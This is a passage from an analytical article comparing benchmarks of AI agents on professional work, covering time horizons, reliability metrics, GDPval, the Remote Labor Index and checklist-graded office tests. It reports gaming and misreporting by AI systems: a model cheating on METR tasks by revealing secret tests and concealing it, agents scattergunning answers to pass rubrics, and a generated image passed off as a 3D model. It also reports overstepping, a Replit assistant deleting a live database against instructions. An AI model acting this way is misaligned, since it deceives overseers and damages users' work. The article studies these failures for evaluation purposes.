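If s is 1, this is Ord's model, and the rate of failure is constant. If s is below 1, the rate falls as a task goes on. Hamilton found values below 1 for every AI model, mostly around 0.6, and a value of about 0.37 for people. This persuaded Ord to withdraw his hypothesis in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. Agents do better on very long tasks than a constant rate implies, and worse on short ones.

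Mythos Preview, released after that, departs from the constant rate in the same direction. Its 80% horizon was about a fifth of 16 hours, whereas a constant rate predicts about a third. If its true 50% horizon was above 16 hours, its 80% horizon was an even smaller fraction of it.

The choice of curve matters most for the success rates that employers are likely to want. These are the results for an agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours:

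| | METR's curve, fitted to Mythos Preview | Constant failure rate | Weibull curve with s = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% horizon | 3 hours 6 minutes | 5 hours 9 minutes | 2 hours 25 minutes |
| 90% horizon | 71 minutes | 2 hours 26 minutes | 42 minutes |
| 99% horizon | 4 minutes | 14 minutes | 50 seconds |
| Success on a 24-hour task | 42% | 35% | 41% |

METR's curve and the Weibull curve give nearly the same result for the 24-hour task, but their 99% horizons differ fivefold. In the fits that Ord compared, the difference was twentyfold. METR's curve fitted the data slightly better, but Ord found the Weibull curve more plausible a priori and concluded that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain".

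Hamilton objects that the logistic curve makes AI systems look perfect on short tasks, when even the best systems make some random errors. This is slightly overstated, since the curve never quite reaches 100%. But a minimum rate of random errors would be a problem for all three curves, because an agent that fails 2% of the time on even the easiest tasks has no 99% horizon.

Zhao shows that the failure rate can appear to fall over time even when agents fail at a constant rate within every task, a point Ord had anticipated in a footnote. The Weibull fits therefore don't establish that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it gets further into a task. Suppose that the rate is constant within each task, but half the tasks have a half-life of ten hours and the other half a half-life of one hour. Average success is 72% on one-hour tasks and 25% on ten-hour tasks, whereas a single constant rate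 that gave 72% at one hour would give only 4% at ten. The overall failure rate appears to fall because nearly all the successes at ten hours come from the tasks with the longer half-life.

Repeated runs can help separate the two explanations. With a constant failure rate, succeeding twice at a one-hour task is as hard as succeeding once at a two-hour task. If agents grew less likely to fail as they went on, the second hour of the long task would be easier than the first, so succeeding twice at the short task would be harder than succeeding once at the long one. In METR's older data, Zhao found that succeeding twice at the short task was easier for all five of the strongest models. The newer data are less clear. The result held for three of the five models that Zhao could test the same way, and for none of ten in a separate check limited to tasks with measured human times.

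Zhao's test rests on assumptions that METR's data cannot confirm, and according to the preprint, AI assistants did much of the mathematics and coding. Even a firm result would have two possible explanations, that errors compound as an agent works or that longer tasks contain harder problems. The difference matters to employers because dividing a long job into short, checked pieces helps against compounding errors but doesn't make a hard problem easier.

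### Reliability apart from accuracy

In the examples so far, an attempt either succeeds or fails. Someone who hands work to an agent also cares whether small changes disrupt its work, whether it can detect its own likely errors, and how much damage it does when it fails. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University, 2026) borrows these concerns from fields such as aviation and nuclear power and turns them into 12 metrics, grouped under consistency, robustness, predictability and safety.

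Consistency covers whether repeated runs of a task have the same outcome, follow similar steps and cost similar amounts. The outcome score is the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the observed success rate on a task. An agent scores 1 if it always succeeds or always fails on any given task, and 0 if it succeeds on half of its runs of every task.

To measure robustness, the group changes the conditions and divides the agent's new accuracy by its original accuracy, capping the result at 1. The changes include making a tool fail, changing date formats and rewording the instructions. For example, an agent that can follow the instruction "cancel my subscription" should also be able to follow "end my plan".

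Predictability depends on how well an agent's stated confidence matches its results. The main score is 1 minus the average of (c − y)², where c is the stated confidence and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. An agent that succeeds half the time but always claims 90% confidence scores 0.59. If it instead gives 95% on the tasks it gets right and 5% on the tasks it fails, it scores almost 1, and a reviewer knows which half of the work to check.

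The safety measure combines how often an agent breaks a rule with how much harm results. Rabanser and colleagues mention an AI assistant from the coding company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions not to. They keep safety out of the overall score because an average would hide the danger of an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1%.

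The group tested 15 models on two benchmarks. Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose considerably, but overall reliability improved only slightly. Models from different companies had similar scores. Consistency and predictability needed the most work.

This is good evidence that higher accuracy does not automatically bring the other qualities, at least for models released by early 2026. But an employer could still depend on the newest models much more than on the oldest, because the group designed its metrics to be independent of accuracy. An agent that always fails counts as perfectly consistent in its outcomes. One that improves from 10% to 90% on every task has an outcome consistency of 0.64 both before and after, although its pass^3 rises from 0.1% to 73%. The consistency score also falls when an agent reaches a correct answer by a different route each time, which matters to an auditor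 but not to someone who only needs the answer.

Predictability is probably the most important of the four for delegating work. An agent that succeeds 70% of the time and reliably flags its doubtful results could save a reviewer more time than one that succeeds 85% of the time but reports the same confidence in every result.

### When a success is not a success

All these measures depend on the assumption that the marker can recognise a success. That assumption failed when METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. The model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task rules out. In one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed what the secret tests checked. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model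 it had previously run on the same scaffold.

The model's 50% horizon depended almost entirely on what METR did with those runs:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those runs out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

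Without the excluded runs, METR had no data on several long tasks that would have been the most useful for estimating the horizon, which is why the interval in the middle row is so wide. METR considered none of the three figures robust. It judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not far beyond its competitors. OpenAI had the right to approve METR's post before publication, but METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

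Counting cheating as failure is right for an employer, who has no use for a copied answer. But the 11.3-hour figure may understate the model's ability, since it might have solved some of the tasks it cheated on honestly if it had found no shortcut. METR also thinks the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, and the whole difference comes from runs that the marking program could have accepted. METR caught them because its reviewers check suspicious runs. A manager who receives a finished program usually sees only that it passes its tests. METR also observed that the model tended to conceal misbehaviour, so she can't rely on its account of how it did the work. Repeating the task might not help either, because an agent that fooled the tests every time would have a perfect pass^k.

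## Deliverables compared with a professional's

In two tests of "expert-level" ability, people compare an AI system's work with an experienced professional's work on the same request. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026, matched or beat the professional in 84.9% of comparisons on one test but only 6.3% of projects on the other.

### GDPval

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) designed *GDPval* to cover the computer-based work that contributes most to the American economy. They took the nine sectors that each produce more than 5% of US GDP and chose about five occupations from each, favouring those with the largest total wages and mostly digital work, for a total of 44 occupations, from lawyers to property managers. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Each task consists of a request, any files it refers to, and the professional's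 own deliverable.

Brand and Burnham (2026) describe one of the tasks in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a review for the research organisation Epoch AI. An account manager at a medical-equipment manufacturer has to prepare a quote for a prospective client. The agent receives the client's request and a spreadsheet of prices, looks up the relevant World Health Organization standards, and returns an Excel file. Half the tasks take a professional four hours or less, but a few very long ones raise the average to about seven hours.

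OpenAI has people grade only a public subset of 220 tasks, five for each occupation. A grader from the same occupation reads the request and the files, then ranks two or more unlabelled deliverables. Each comparison takes more than an hour on average. For the 2025 results, each model attempted each task three times and three graders judged each attempt, so each model's score came from 1,980 comparisons.

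Graders could sometimes have guessed who had done the work, even without labels. OpenAI's models used a lot of em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself as Grok. A grader with strong feelings about AI could therefore have favored or penalized its work.

The result is the win-or-tie rate. A rate of 50% is not quite parity, because ties count in the AI's favour. If graders call a share T of comparisons ties, two equally good workers split the remaining wins between them, and each has a win-or-tie rate of:

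T + (1 − T)/2 = (1 + T)/2

The best model in the 2025 paper, Claude Opus 4.1, had a win-or-tie rate of 47.6%, which is below parity whatever the share of ties. Brand and Burnham report that GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% by February 2026 (60% wins and 14% ties). Parity at that share of ties would be 57%, so graders clearly preferred the model's work overall. In April, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) gave rates of 80.3% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, 83.0% for GPT-5.4 and 84.9% for GPT-5.5, which lost to the professional in only about 15% of comparisons.

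Small differences between these scores probably mean little. GPT-5.5 Pro, a version meant for harder questions, scored 82.3%, slightly less than the ordinary GPT-5.5. Scores may also be unable to rise much further, since expert graders agreed with one another only 71% of the time and even a much better worker would lose some comparisons. The tables in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, published with that model in September 2026, do not include GDPval.

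### Why models lost, and how badly

In the 2025 comparisons, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 lost most often because they did not fully follow the instructions. Gemini and Grok often failed to provide promised files, ignored the data in the reference files, or used the wrong format. GPT-5 followed instructions better and lost mainly on formatting. All the models sometimes made up data or got a calculation wrong.

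Some of the formatting faults had little to do with professional skill. More than half of GPT-5's PDFs contained stray black squares. Patwardhan and colleagues used a general prompt to instruct the model, among other things, to convert its files to images and look at them before submitting. The black squares disappeared, the share of PowerPoint files with glaring errors fell from 86% to 64%, and the model's win rate rose by five percentage points.

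A second group of experts rated the GPT-5 deliverables that had lost to a professional's. About 3% of the ratings were "catastrophic", a category for work that would do harm, such as a wrong diagnosis or an insult to a customer. About 26% were "bad", meaning unfit for use. In 23%, the second expert disagreed with the first and preferred the model's version. The remaining ratings, just under half, were "acceptable but subpar", meaning someone could have used the work but the professional's was better.

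A win-or-tie rate is therefore a poor measure of how much of the work is usable. GPT-5's win rate in the paper was 39%, so it lost at most 61% of comparisons. If 29% of those losses were bad or catastrophic, at most 18% of its deliverables were unfit for use. GPT-5 was well short of parity with professionals in 2025, but an employer could probably have used four in five of its deliverables in some form even then.

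This estimate applies to complete briefs. In a side experiment, the group cut the requests to an average of 42% of their original length by leaving out details such as where to find a figure in the files, how to approach the problem or what format to use. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context, so part of its score on the full tasks depended on instructions that a busy manager might not have written down.

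### A ranking without people

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs its own version of the benchmark, GDPval-AA, using the public tasks and the same scaffold for every model. According to Brand and Burnham, it had Gemini 3 Pro compare other models' deliverables two at a time. It turns the results into Elo scores, which are also used to rank chess players. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA Leaderboard* ranked Claude Opus 4.8 first with 1890 points and GPT-5.5 second with 1769. On the usual Elo scale, that 121-point lead means Opus 4.8 should win about two in three comparisons against GPT-5.5.

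That prediction depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 1,000 points to every model's score would not change the odds. Artificial Analysis doesn't include professionals' deliverables in the comparisons, which would be needed to place professionals on the scale. The ranking could be the same whether all the models were worse than the professionals or better. A model that gains 100 points has improved relative to other models, but it may still be far behind the professionals or may have already been ahead of them.

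GDPval-AA is still useful for comparing models, and because they share a scaffold, we can also compare how they work. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra took 24 turns per GDPval task at its highest effort setting, compared with 45 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 60 for Claude Fable 5.1.

### The Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses jobs that people had already done, most of them for paying clients. The researchers came mainly from the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and Scale AI, which supplies data and evaluations to AI developers. They bought past work from freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace, and added some projects from elsewhere. The 240 projects they kept include product animations, architectural drawings, browser games, music arrangements and data dashboards. The average project took the freelancer 28.9 hours and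 cost $633, while the medians were 11.5 hours and $200.

The benchmark excludes work that requires talking to the client or working in a team. It also excludes content writing and related categories, partly because AI could already do many of those projects and including them would have revealed little. The automation rate is therefore not an estimate of how much freelance work AI can do, and it would presumably have been higher with the writing jobs included.

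Three evaluators compare each AI deliverable with the freelancer's, and the majority decides. To pass, the AI's version must satisfy the brief at least as well as the freelancer's, so that "a reasonable client" would accept it as the commissioned work. If the freelancer's version has minor flaws, the AI's may have similar ones. The group first tried detailed rubrics, but found that a design could meet every item and still fall below professional standards.

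The evaluators agreed with each other 94.4% of the time, but this is weak evidence that their judgments were right, because almost every deliverable failed. Two people who each passed a random 3% of the deliverables would also agree 94% of the time. The group's audits are better evidence. The group rechecked every deliverable that evaluators had passed, and two of its members reviewed 50 randomly chosen projects and found none that evaluators had wrongly failed. However, finding no errors in 50 projects is compatible with an error rate of up to 5.8%, so the best agent's true pass rate at launch could have been about 8% instead of the reported 2.5%.

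That agent was the general-purpose Manus, and its 2.5% in October 2025 amounted to six projects. Claude Opus 4.6 had reached 4.2% by February 2026. In July, the Center for AI Safety published results for three newer models: 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and about 16% for Claude Fable 5.

Sources give two figures for Fable 5. Clark (2026), in the newsletter issue *Import AI 464* of 6 July, quotes 16.1%, while the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* and the leaderboard on Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* give 15.8%. The difference probably reflects incomplete grading. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, evaluators had been able to grade only 218 of the 240 projects before the US government restricted access to the model, and the rate would have been 14.6% if Fable 5 had failed all the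 others. Both 16.1% of 218 and 14.6% of 240 correspond to 35 successes, while 15.8% of 240 corresponds to 38. Evaluators probably graded the last 22 projects later and passed three of them, although neither the Center for AI Safety nor Scale Labs explains the change. Fable 5 still led the leaderboard on 23 July, before the release of GPT-6 Astra.

The Center for AI Safety also tried replacing the human evaluators with an AI judge that opened the files and decided whether a client would accept them. The developers adjusted the judge until it matched the human pass rate on older models. On newer models it passed far too many projects. It passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, compared with 6.3% for people, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.3%. But it ranked the models in nearly the right order. An AI judge can evidently rank systems well and still be wrong by a factor of two or three about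 how much of their work is acceptable, which is another reason not to treat GDPval-AA as a comparison with people.

### How an agent fails a project

In one of the projects, an apartment owner wants a new bathroom and a better furniture layout. The agent receives a scanned plan from the property register, photographs of the bathroom and some measurements. It has to return three bathroom designs, each with at least three realistic images and a 3D model, and six furniture layouts. It also has to trace the original plan in a computer-aided design (CAD) program and draw plans for lighting, electrical outlets, floor finishes and the position of the toilet. The freelancer reported spending 22 hours on the project.

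GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of the finished bathroom, but it had made it with an image generator. The 3D model was malformed and had no surface textures. A client who wanted to move the basin, or a builder who needed to see how the room fitted together, could not have used it. Anyone who looks only at the picture will miss the fault, and an AI judge that can't reliably operate 3D software is likely to miss it too.

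Fable 5 drew a more accurate floor plan and built a more detailed 3D model than the other two systems, but the Center for AI Safety did not consider the work acceptable as a finished product. It judged Fable 5's attempts at two other projects, an engagement ring and an advertisement for a tree-care company, the same way. The ring looked good at first glance, but the prongs holding the stone were crudely rounded.

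Earlier agents made more basic mistakes. Mazeika and colleagues sorted the evaluators' comments from the first round and found that 46% of deliverables were of poor quality, 36% were incomplete and 18% contained corrupt or unusable files. One of the incomplete deliverables was a video that ran for eight seconds instead of eight minutes. About 15% of deliverables were inconsistent. For example, a house changed its appearance from one view to the next. Many deliverables had more than one of these faults.

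### Why the two tests disagree

The gap has persisted as both scores have risen:

| Date | Best GDPval win-or-tie rate reported | Best Remote Labor Index automation rate reported |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2025 | 47.6% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 2.5% (Manus) |
| February 2026 | 74% (GPT-5.2 Pro) | 4.2% (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| April 2026 | 84.9% (GPT-5.5) | No new result |
| July 2026 | No new result | 15.8% (Claude Fable 5) |

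So far, task length seems to explain less of the gap between GDPval and the Remote Labor Index than the kind of work does. The average Remote Labor Index project takes about four times as long as the average GDPval task, and on GDPval, models did best on tasks of under two hours and steadily worse on longer ones. But on the Remote Labor Index, success rates stayed level or rose slightly with the freelancer's hours. The Center for AI Safety points out that transcribing a piece of music is quick for a skilled person but still beyond the agents, while the agents can finish some coding or digital art in minutes that would take a person hours. The Remote Labor Index pattern is based on few successes (GPT-5.5 had only 15), so it could change as models improve.

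GDPval tasks are mostly research and writing, and agents usually return text or Office files. The freelance projects mostly call for visual or audio work, which models are generally worse at producing and checking. An agent can check a memo by rereading it, but it has to play a game or watch an animation to check those. Mazeika and colleagues attribute many of the failures to agents being unable to inspect and correct their work.

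File formats make this harder. The agents work on Linux computers, where Photoshop and the design program Fusion 360 don't run, so they have to use less capable substitutes such as GIMP and FreeCAD. In one early scaffold, agents made videos by calling Google's Veo 3, so every model's videos had Veo's weaknesses, such as its trouble with written words.

The freelance projects also have more parts that can go wrong. Most GDPval tasks ask for a single file, whereas the apartment brief lists eleven kinds of item. An agent that got each kind right 85% of the time, independently of the others, would get all eleven right only 17% of the time. Real errors are not independent, and a client might forgive one, but the same level of skill could still produce a high score on single files and a low score on whole projects.

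Time limits and scaffolds probably made the early automation rates too low. By default, agents had one hour for projects that took people an average of 29 hours, and little of the relevant software was preinstalled. An attempt cost $2.34 on average. The scaffold alone could double a score. GPT-5 automated 1.7% of projects using typed commands and 0.8% using a desktop with a mouse and keyboard. However, the test's developers told Brand and Burnham that they had extended the time limit and installed more software before testing Claude Opus 4.5, which still automated only about 4%. Poor scaffolds therefore can't account for most of the gap.

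By July 2026, agents had up to 24 hours, a graphics processor where a project needed one, and more than 30 professional applications. A second agent criticised each deliverable as a demanding client would, and the first revised it until the critic was satisfied or the budget ran out. The budget was $50 per project for most models and $150 for Fable 5, which charges more for the same amount of text. These changes must account for some of the rise from 2.5% to 15.8%, but how much is unknown because nobody has reported an older model's score with the new setup.

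The evaluators also answer different questions. A GDPval grader chooses between two files, and the AI's version can win even if neither is good enough to send to a customer. On the Remote Labor Index, the AI's version has to be acceptable to a client and at least as good as the freelancer's. Its evaluators know which version is the freelancer's, and their training covers typical AI faults, so they may be stricter with the AI's. They spend about 11 minutes on each comparison and can stop at the first serious flaw. A longer look might not help the agents, though, because it could also reveal more flaws.

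### "As good as an expert"

On GDPval, a model matches an expert when a grader from the same occupation compares one attempt from each against a complete brief and doesn't prefer the expert's. On the Remote Labor Index, a model matches a paid freelancer when a client would accept its whole project in place of the freelancer's. The second standard is closer to that of a real sale, but Brand and Burnham think the tasks in both tests are too self-contained for a high score to show that AI could take over a whole profession.

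Employers seldom hold interns to either standard. The professionals who wrote GDPval's tasks had 14 years' experience on average, and the freelancers recruited for the Remote Labor Index had logged 2,341 hours on Upwork on average. A supervisor who asks an intern for a budget expects to correct it and get a second draft. Patwardhan and colleagues note that supervisors commonly review this kind of work even when a professional has done it. "Acceptable but subpar" is a decent result for a first draft, and an architect might save an afternoon by correcting Fable 5's floor plan instead of drawing her own.

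An intern's supervisor would consider the bathroom picture more serious than a clumsy model. She can correct the model, but if an intern passed off a generated image as a view of it, she would have to start checking everything else he gave her. Neither test penalizes an agent more for this than for an honest failure.

The most direct evidence would come from interns doing the same tasks, with graders who don't know whose work they are judging. Neither GDPval nor the Remote Labor Index includes interns. If marketing interns matched the veterans in a quarter of GDPval comparisons, for example, GPT-5 would already have been ahead of the interns in 2025. The Remote Labor Index would need a separate comparison for each trade, because it measures one system against specialists in 23 kinds of work. An architecture student might manage the apartment, but both the student and most experienced architects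 would probably fail the music arrangement and the earbud animation.

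## Office tasks graded by checklist

Several newer benchmarks grade an agent's work with a program or a rubric (a list of criteria that experts write in advance) instead of comparing it with a professional's. In most of them, the agent also has to find the files it needs among many others.

### A junior analyst's request

*APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents on the work of investment banking analysts, management consultants and corporate lawyers. The researchers work for Mercor, which recruits professionals to produce training data and tests for AI developers. Teams of these professionals spent five to ten days acting out each of 33 invented projects. One person played the client, others played partners or associates, and together they wrote the emails, spreadsheets and slide decks the project would generate. Each project became a "world" with an average of 166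 files, along with mail, chat, a calendar and office software. The professionals then wrote 480 tasks, each of which an agent can complete using the files in a single world.

In one of the shorter tasks, a colleague wants the price-to-earnings (P/E) ratio for Kenvue, a consumer health company with the ticker KVUE. The agent must find the team's discounted cash flow (DCF) model, a spreadsheet that estimates a company's value from the cash it should generate in future, and use its estimated value per share as the price. It must then find the annual financials dated 23 December 2025 and divide that price by the diluted earnings per share, which allow for shares the company may still have to issue. If the model gave $20 a share and diluted earnings were $0.80 a share, the answer would be 25.00.

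The division is easy, but a reply that used an older spreadsheet would look just as plausible, and the colleague could catch the mistake only by opening the files herself. Other tasks call for more judgment. Brand and Burnham describe one in which the agent decides whether a data breach exposed personal data as European privacy law defines it. The files also cover an unrelated client and the privacy laws of other places.

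The experts estimated that a professional would need 1.8 hours per task on average. Colleagues who had not seen the tasks did 96 of them from scratch in an average of 1.37 hours, compared with an estimated 1.70 hours for those tasks. The true average for the whole set is therefore probably closer to 1.5 hours.

Each rubric has between one and ten criteria, four on average, and an attempt passes only if it meets all of them. At the launch in January 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Flash came first with 24.0% and GPT-5.2 second with 23.0%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Gemini 3 Flash passed all eight attempts on only 13.4% of the tasks.

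These tasks are harder than a fair sample of an analyst's requests would be, because the experts could test drafts on GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro and revise them in response. This may have lowered those three models' scores in particular. All three scored about 18%, and the experts did not use the two highest-scoring models.

### From 24% to 84%

Claude Opus 4.6 had reached 30% by February, according to Brand and Burnham, and Mercor later announced a score of 49.6% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. In early July, Mercor's researchers discovered that models were raising their scores by giving several answers when the files supported only one, which *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1* (Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues, 2026) calls "scattergunning". A model might, for example, value a company using both the mean and the median of some figure, where a banker would pick one. The rubrics only checked that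 the right answer appeared, so wrong answers did not lower the score. Mercor withdrew or withheld the scores of models that did this.

The revised version, released in September, has 240 tasks. A new judge model gives no credit for a criterion if the agent scattergunned its answers, and the instructions warn agents about this. Experts audited the tasks three times to make sure each had a single correct answer, and added missing information to the emails and other files. The clearer tasks raised scores overall. Claude Fable 5.1 led in September with 68.6%, and by late November Gemini 4 Carbon had reached 84.2%, according to Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*.

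The 24% and 84% scores therefore come from different tests. The rise from 68.6% to 84.2% on the revised version is a fairer comparison, and it is a large gain for less than three months.

Scores on APEX-Agents could partly reflect practice on similar tasks. Vidgen and colleagues published all 480 original tasks with their rubrics and model answers, and Mercor advertises on *The AI Productivity Index for Agents* that it licenses more than 50,000 other tasks from the same network of experts. Training on such tasks may teach a model to do analysts' work, or just to handle what Mercor's experts tend to ask. Results on different material suggest some caution, since Gemini 4 Argon scored 82.4% on APEX-Agents but only 27.4% on Harvey LAB, a set of legal tasks that Mercor runs with the legal AI company Harvey. Harvey LAB grades finished documents such as memos and edited contracts, whereas 88% of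 the original APEX-Agents tasks required only a written reply.

Bennett and colleagues also recorded whether agents looked for guidance. They told every agent in its instructions that the emails and other files might contain relevant preferences, such as how the firm usually does a calculation. Gemini 3.8 Flash searched the communications in 93.1% of its runs, but GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 did so in only about 15%, even though both did considerably better when they searched. A supervisor might have to remind an intern once or twice to check how the firm does things, but these two models usually didn't search the communications even with a reminder in the instructions for every run.

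### Projects from 55 sub-industries

*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) covers much more of the economy. The group, led from the University of California, Berkeley, asked professionals in 55 sub-industries for projects that had taken them days or weeks, turned these into 1,490 tasks and made about a tenth of the tasks public. One task is to move a running cheetah from one video into another, which involves tracking the animal, cutting it out frame by frame and matching the colours.

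Programs grade most of the results. For a task that involves planning a cutting tool's path, the program first checks whether the tool would collide with anything. A plan with a collision scores zero, however accurate the rest of it is. Otherwise, the program measures how closely the finished shape would match the reference.

In June 2026, the best system was OpenAI's coding agent Codex running GPT-5.5, which fully completed 24.0% of the public tasks. Its results varied greatly across the three difficulty tiers:

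| Tier | Tasks | Fully completed | Average score with partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-Term | 67 | 38.1% | 64.7% |
| Full-Spectrum (at least one task per sub-industry) | 55 | 22.7% | 36.0% |
| Last-Exam | 38 | 0% | 11.2% |

No system completed more than one of the 38 hardest tasks. This is partly by design, since the group describes this tier as tasks on which most agents score zero.

Sun and colleagues found that about three-quarters of Claude Opus 4.7's failures came from misunderstanding the task or choosing the wrong approach. They concluded that agents mainly lacked specialist knowledge. A third of the public tasks call primarily for graphical software, such as a design program, but agents often wrote improvised scripts instead of using the program that an intern from the relevant trade would know to open.

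Scores have since risen above 40%. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, a leaderboard from a company that helps fund the benchmark, listed Gemini 4 Carbon at 45.9% in late November. That result is not directly comparable with June's 24.0%, because the newer version has 122 public tasks and the June version had 152. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 38.2% on the 147 tasks of an archived leaderboard, Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam*, and 43.4% on version 1.1. GPT-6 Astra scored 34.2% and 42.6%. The change of tasks therefore probably added between five and eight points, and most of the remaining rise is likely to be real progress.

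### Nineteen criteria out of twenty

Colleagues often make requests in a sentence or two, without mentioning the real problem. *DAYJOB* (Finley, Panavas and colleagues, 2026), written for the data company Surge AI, has 130 tasks in this style, 50 in healthcare and 80 in finance. The average request is 49 words long in healthcare and 81 in finance, compared with 337 in GDPval's public tasks. The agent receives 20 to 26 files per task on average, including irrelevant, outdated and contradictory ones, and is not allowed to ask questions. A professional would need an estimated 13.6 hours on average for a healthcare task and 16.6 for a finance task.

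In one finance task, a colleague is about to send a new client the first reports on its investment fund and asks whether anything should stop her. The fund holds shares in a company called Nerovexa. A screenshot gives the share price in South African cents, but someone has entered it as rand, so a holding worth about $260,000 appears as $26 million.

The rubric has 20 criteria. The agent has to find the Nerovexa error, state its size to within a few hundred thousand dollars, and advise against sending the reports until someone corrects the price. It should also point out that typing in prices by hand is a weak control. It fails a criterion if it wrongly flags another share, whose price is correct after a stock split.

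Suppose an agent meets 19 of the 20 criteria but says the reports can go out once someone confirms whether the price is in cents or rand. It scores 95% with partial credit but fails under DAYJOB's main measure, which counts only attempts that meet every criterion. It should fail, because confirming the unit does not remove the extra $25.7 million from the reports. But an agent that fixed the price and forgot to mention the weak control would also score 95% and fail, although the client would receive correct reports. Neither measure distinguishes between these mistakes, because every criterion has the same weight.

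GPT-5.6 Sol did worse than either of these imaginary agents. It found two smaller pricing errors, with a net effect of $132,000, and recommended holding the reports. But it did not question the Nerovexa price, and it wrote that it had found nothing else to prevent the reports' release. A colleague who relied on its memo would have corrected the two smaller errors and sent out the reports with the wrong Nerovexa price.

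Finley and colleagues tested 30 combinations of model and reasoning setting in September 2026, with five attempts at each task. Claude Opus 5.5 came first in both fields. Its results depended heavily on how many mistakes were allowed:

| Requirement | Healthcare | Finance |
|---|---|---|
| Every criterion | 24.7% | 23.9% |
| All but one criterion | 37.8% | 32.9% |
| At least 90% of criteria | 62.4% | 58.3% |

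Strict marking explains part of the low completion rates, but more than a third of Opus 5.5's attempts missed over a tenth of the criteria. The median system fully completed 0.6% of attempts in healthcare and 2.5% in finance.

Many failures began with an assumption that the files contradicted. An urgent-care clinician wanted lab results interpreted before sending home a patient with "textbook Bell's Palsy", a facial weakness that usually passes. The chart mentioned neck pain after moving furniture and slightly slurred speech, which can be signs of a torn artery and a stroke. GPT-5.6 Sol considered a vascular cause in its reasoning, decided not to question the diagnosis "unless necessary", and found the discharge reasonable. A human intern might also defer to the clinician, but could ask her about the neck pain.

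Other agents reasoned consistently from wrong figures. Qwen 3.8 Max had to compare the costs of printing cheques in-house and outsourcing. It counted electronic payments as cheques and got 2,838 cheques for 2025 instead of 138. It recommended outsourcing, which costs more at the true volume.

### Colleagues and unwanted chores

An agent in a real office could ask someone how many cheques the company prints. *TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2025) was an early attempt at a test that lets agents ask colleagues for information. Finley and colleagues describe it as a simulated software company with internal websites and simulated colleagues. *Work Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, places it among tests of business rules, workflows and shared records. Simulated colleagues make a test more like office work, but they don't have years of shared experience with the agent or a stake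 in the result.

A benchmark's usefulness also depends on which tasks its developers choose. *JobBench* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) draws on a survey in which more than 1,500 American workers rated how much they wanted to hand each of their duties to AI. Its 130 tasks cover 35 occupations with high total pay and an average rating above the middle of the scale. Reporters, for example, most wanted help checking facts against source material. The corresponding task is to compare several years of water-quality data with official guidance and identify the communities at risk.

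Many supervisors choose work for interns in a similar way, often giving them the jobs nobody else wants. But wanting to delegate a task doesn't show that delegating it would save time, since a reporter, for example, may still have to check the water data herself.

The best result in May 2026 was 45.9%, for Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder half of the tasks. This score is based on points earned, whereas the headline figures for APEX-Agents and DAYJOB are shares of tasks completed. Li and colleagues group the criteria into chains, and an agent earns a chain's points only if it meets every criterion in that chain. An agent that reports the right number but skips the step that justifies it gets nothing for that chain, though it can still earn points from other chains.

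Scores were 26 to 31 points higher on the easier half, which covers the same occupations. Those tasks need no web search, and their files contradict each other less. They also require fewer deliverables, so messy information explains only part of the gap.

### Whether a model can mark the work

A language model does all the marking in JobBench, APEX-Agents and DAYJOB. To check their judge, Vidgen and colleagues had experts mark 747 criteria without seeing its decisions. The experts and the model agreed on 98.5% of them, well above the 71.6% agreement that a judge would reach by failing everything. In the Remote Labor Index, by contrast, an AI judge passed at least twice as many recent projects as people did. Checking that a reply contains the right ratio is much easier than deciding whether a client would accept a bathroom design.

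Graders can agree on every criterion in a flawed rubric. The original APEX-Agents rubrics rewarded scattergunning, or offering several answers, because no criterion required an answer to commit to one figure. People also had trouble spotting hedges, which can look like harmless notes in brackets. The judge for version 1.1 was more accurate than the average of three human graders, but it wrongly failed 8.0% of the criteria that answers met, compared with 5.3% for a judge without the special instructions.

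A judge's small error rate matters more when the rubric is long. The original APEX-Agents judge wrongly failed 1.9% of the criteria that an answer had met. If such errors were independent, a perfect answer would pass a four-criterion rubric 93% of the time and a 50-criterion rubric only 38% of the time. DAYJOB's rubrics have about 50 criteria, and Finley and colleagues report no comparison between their judge's grades and those of people.

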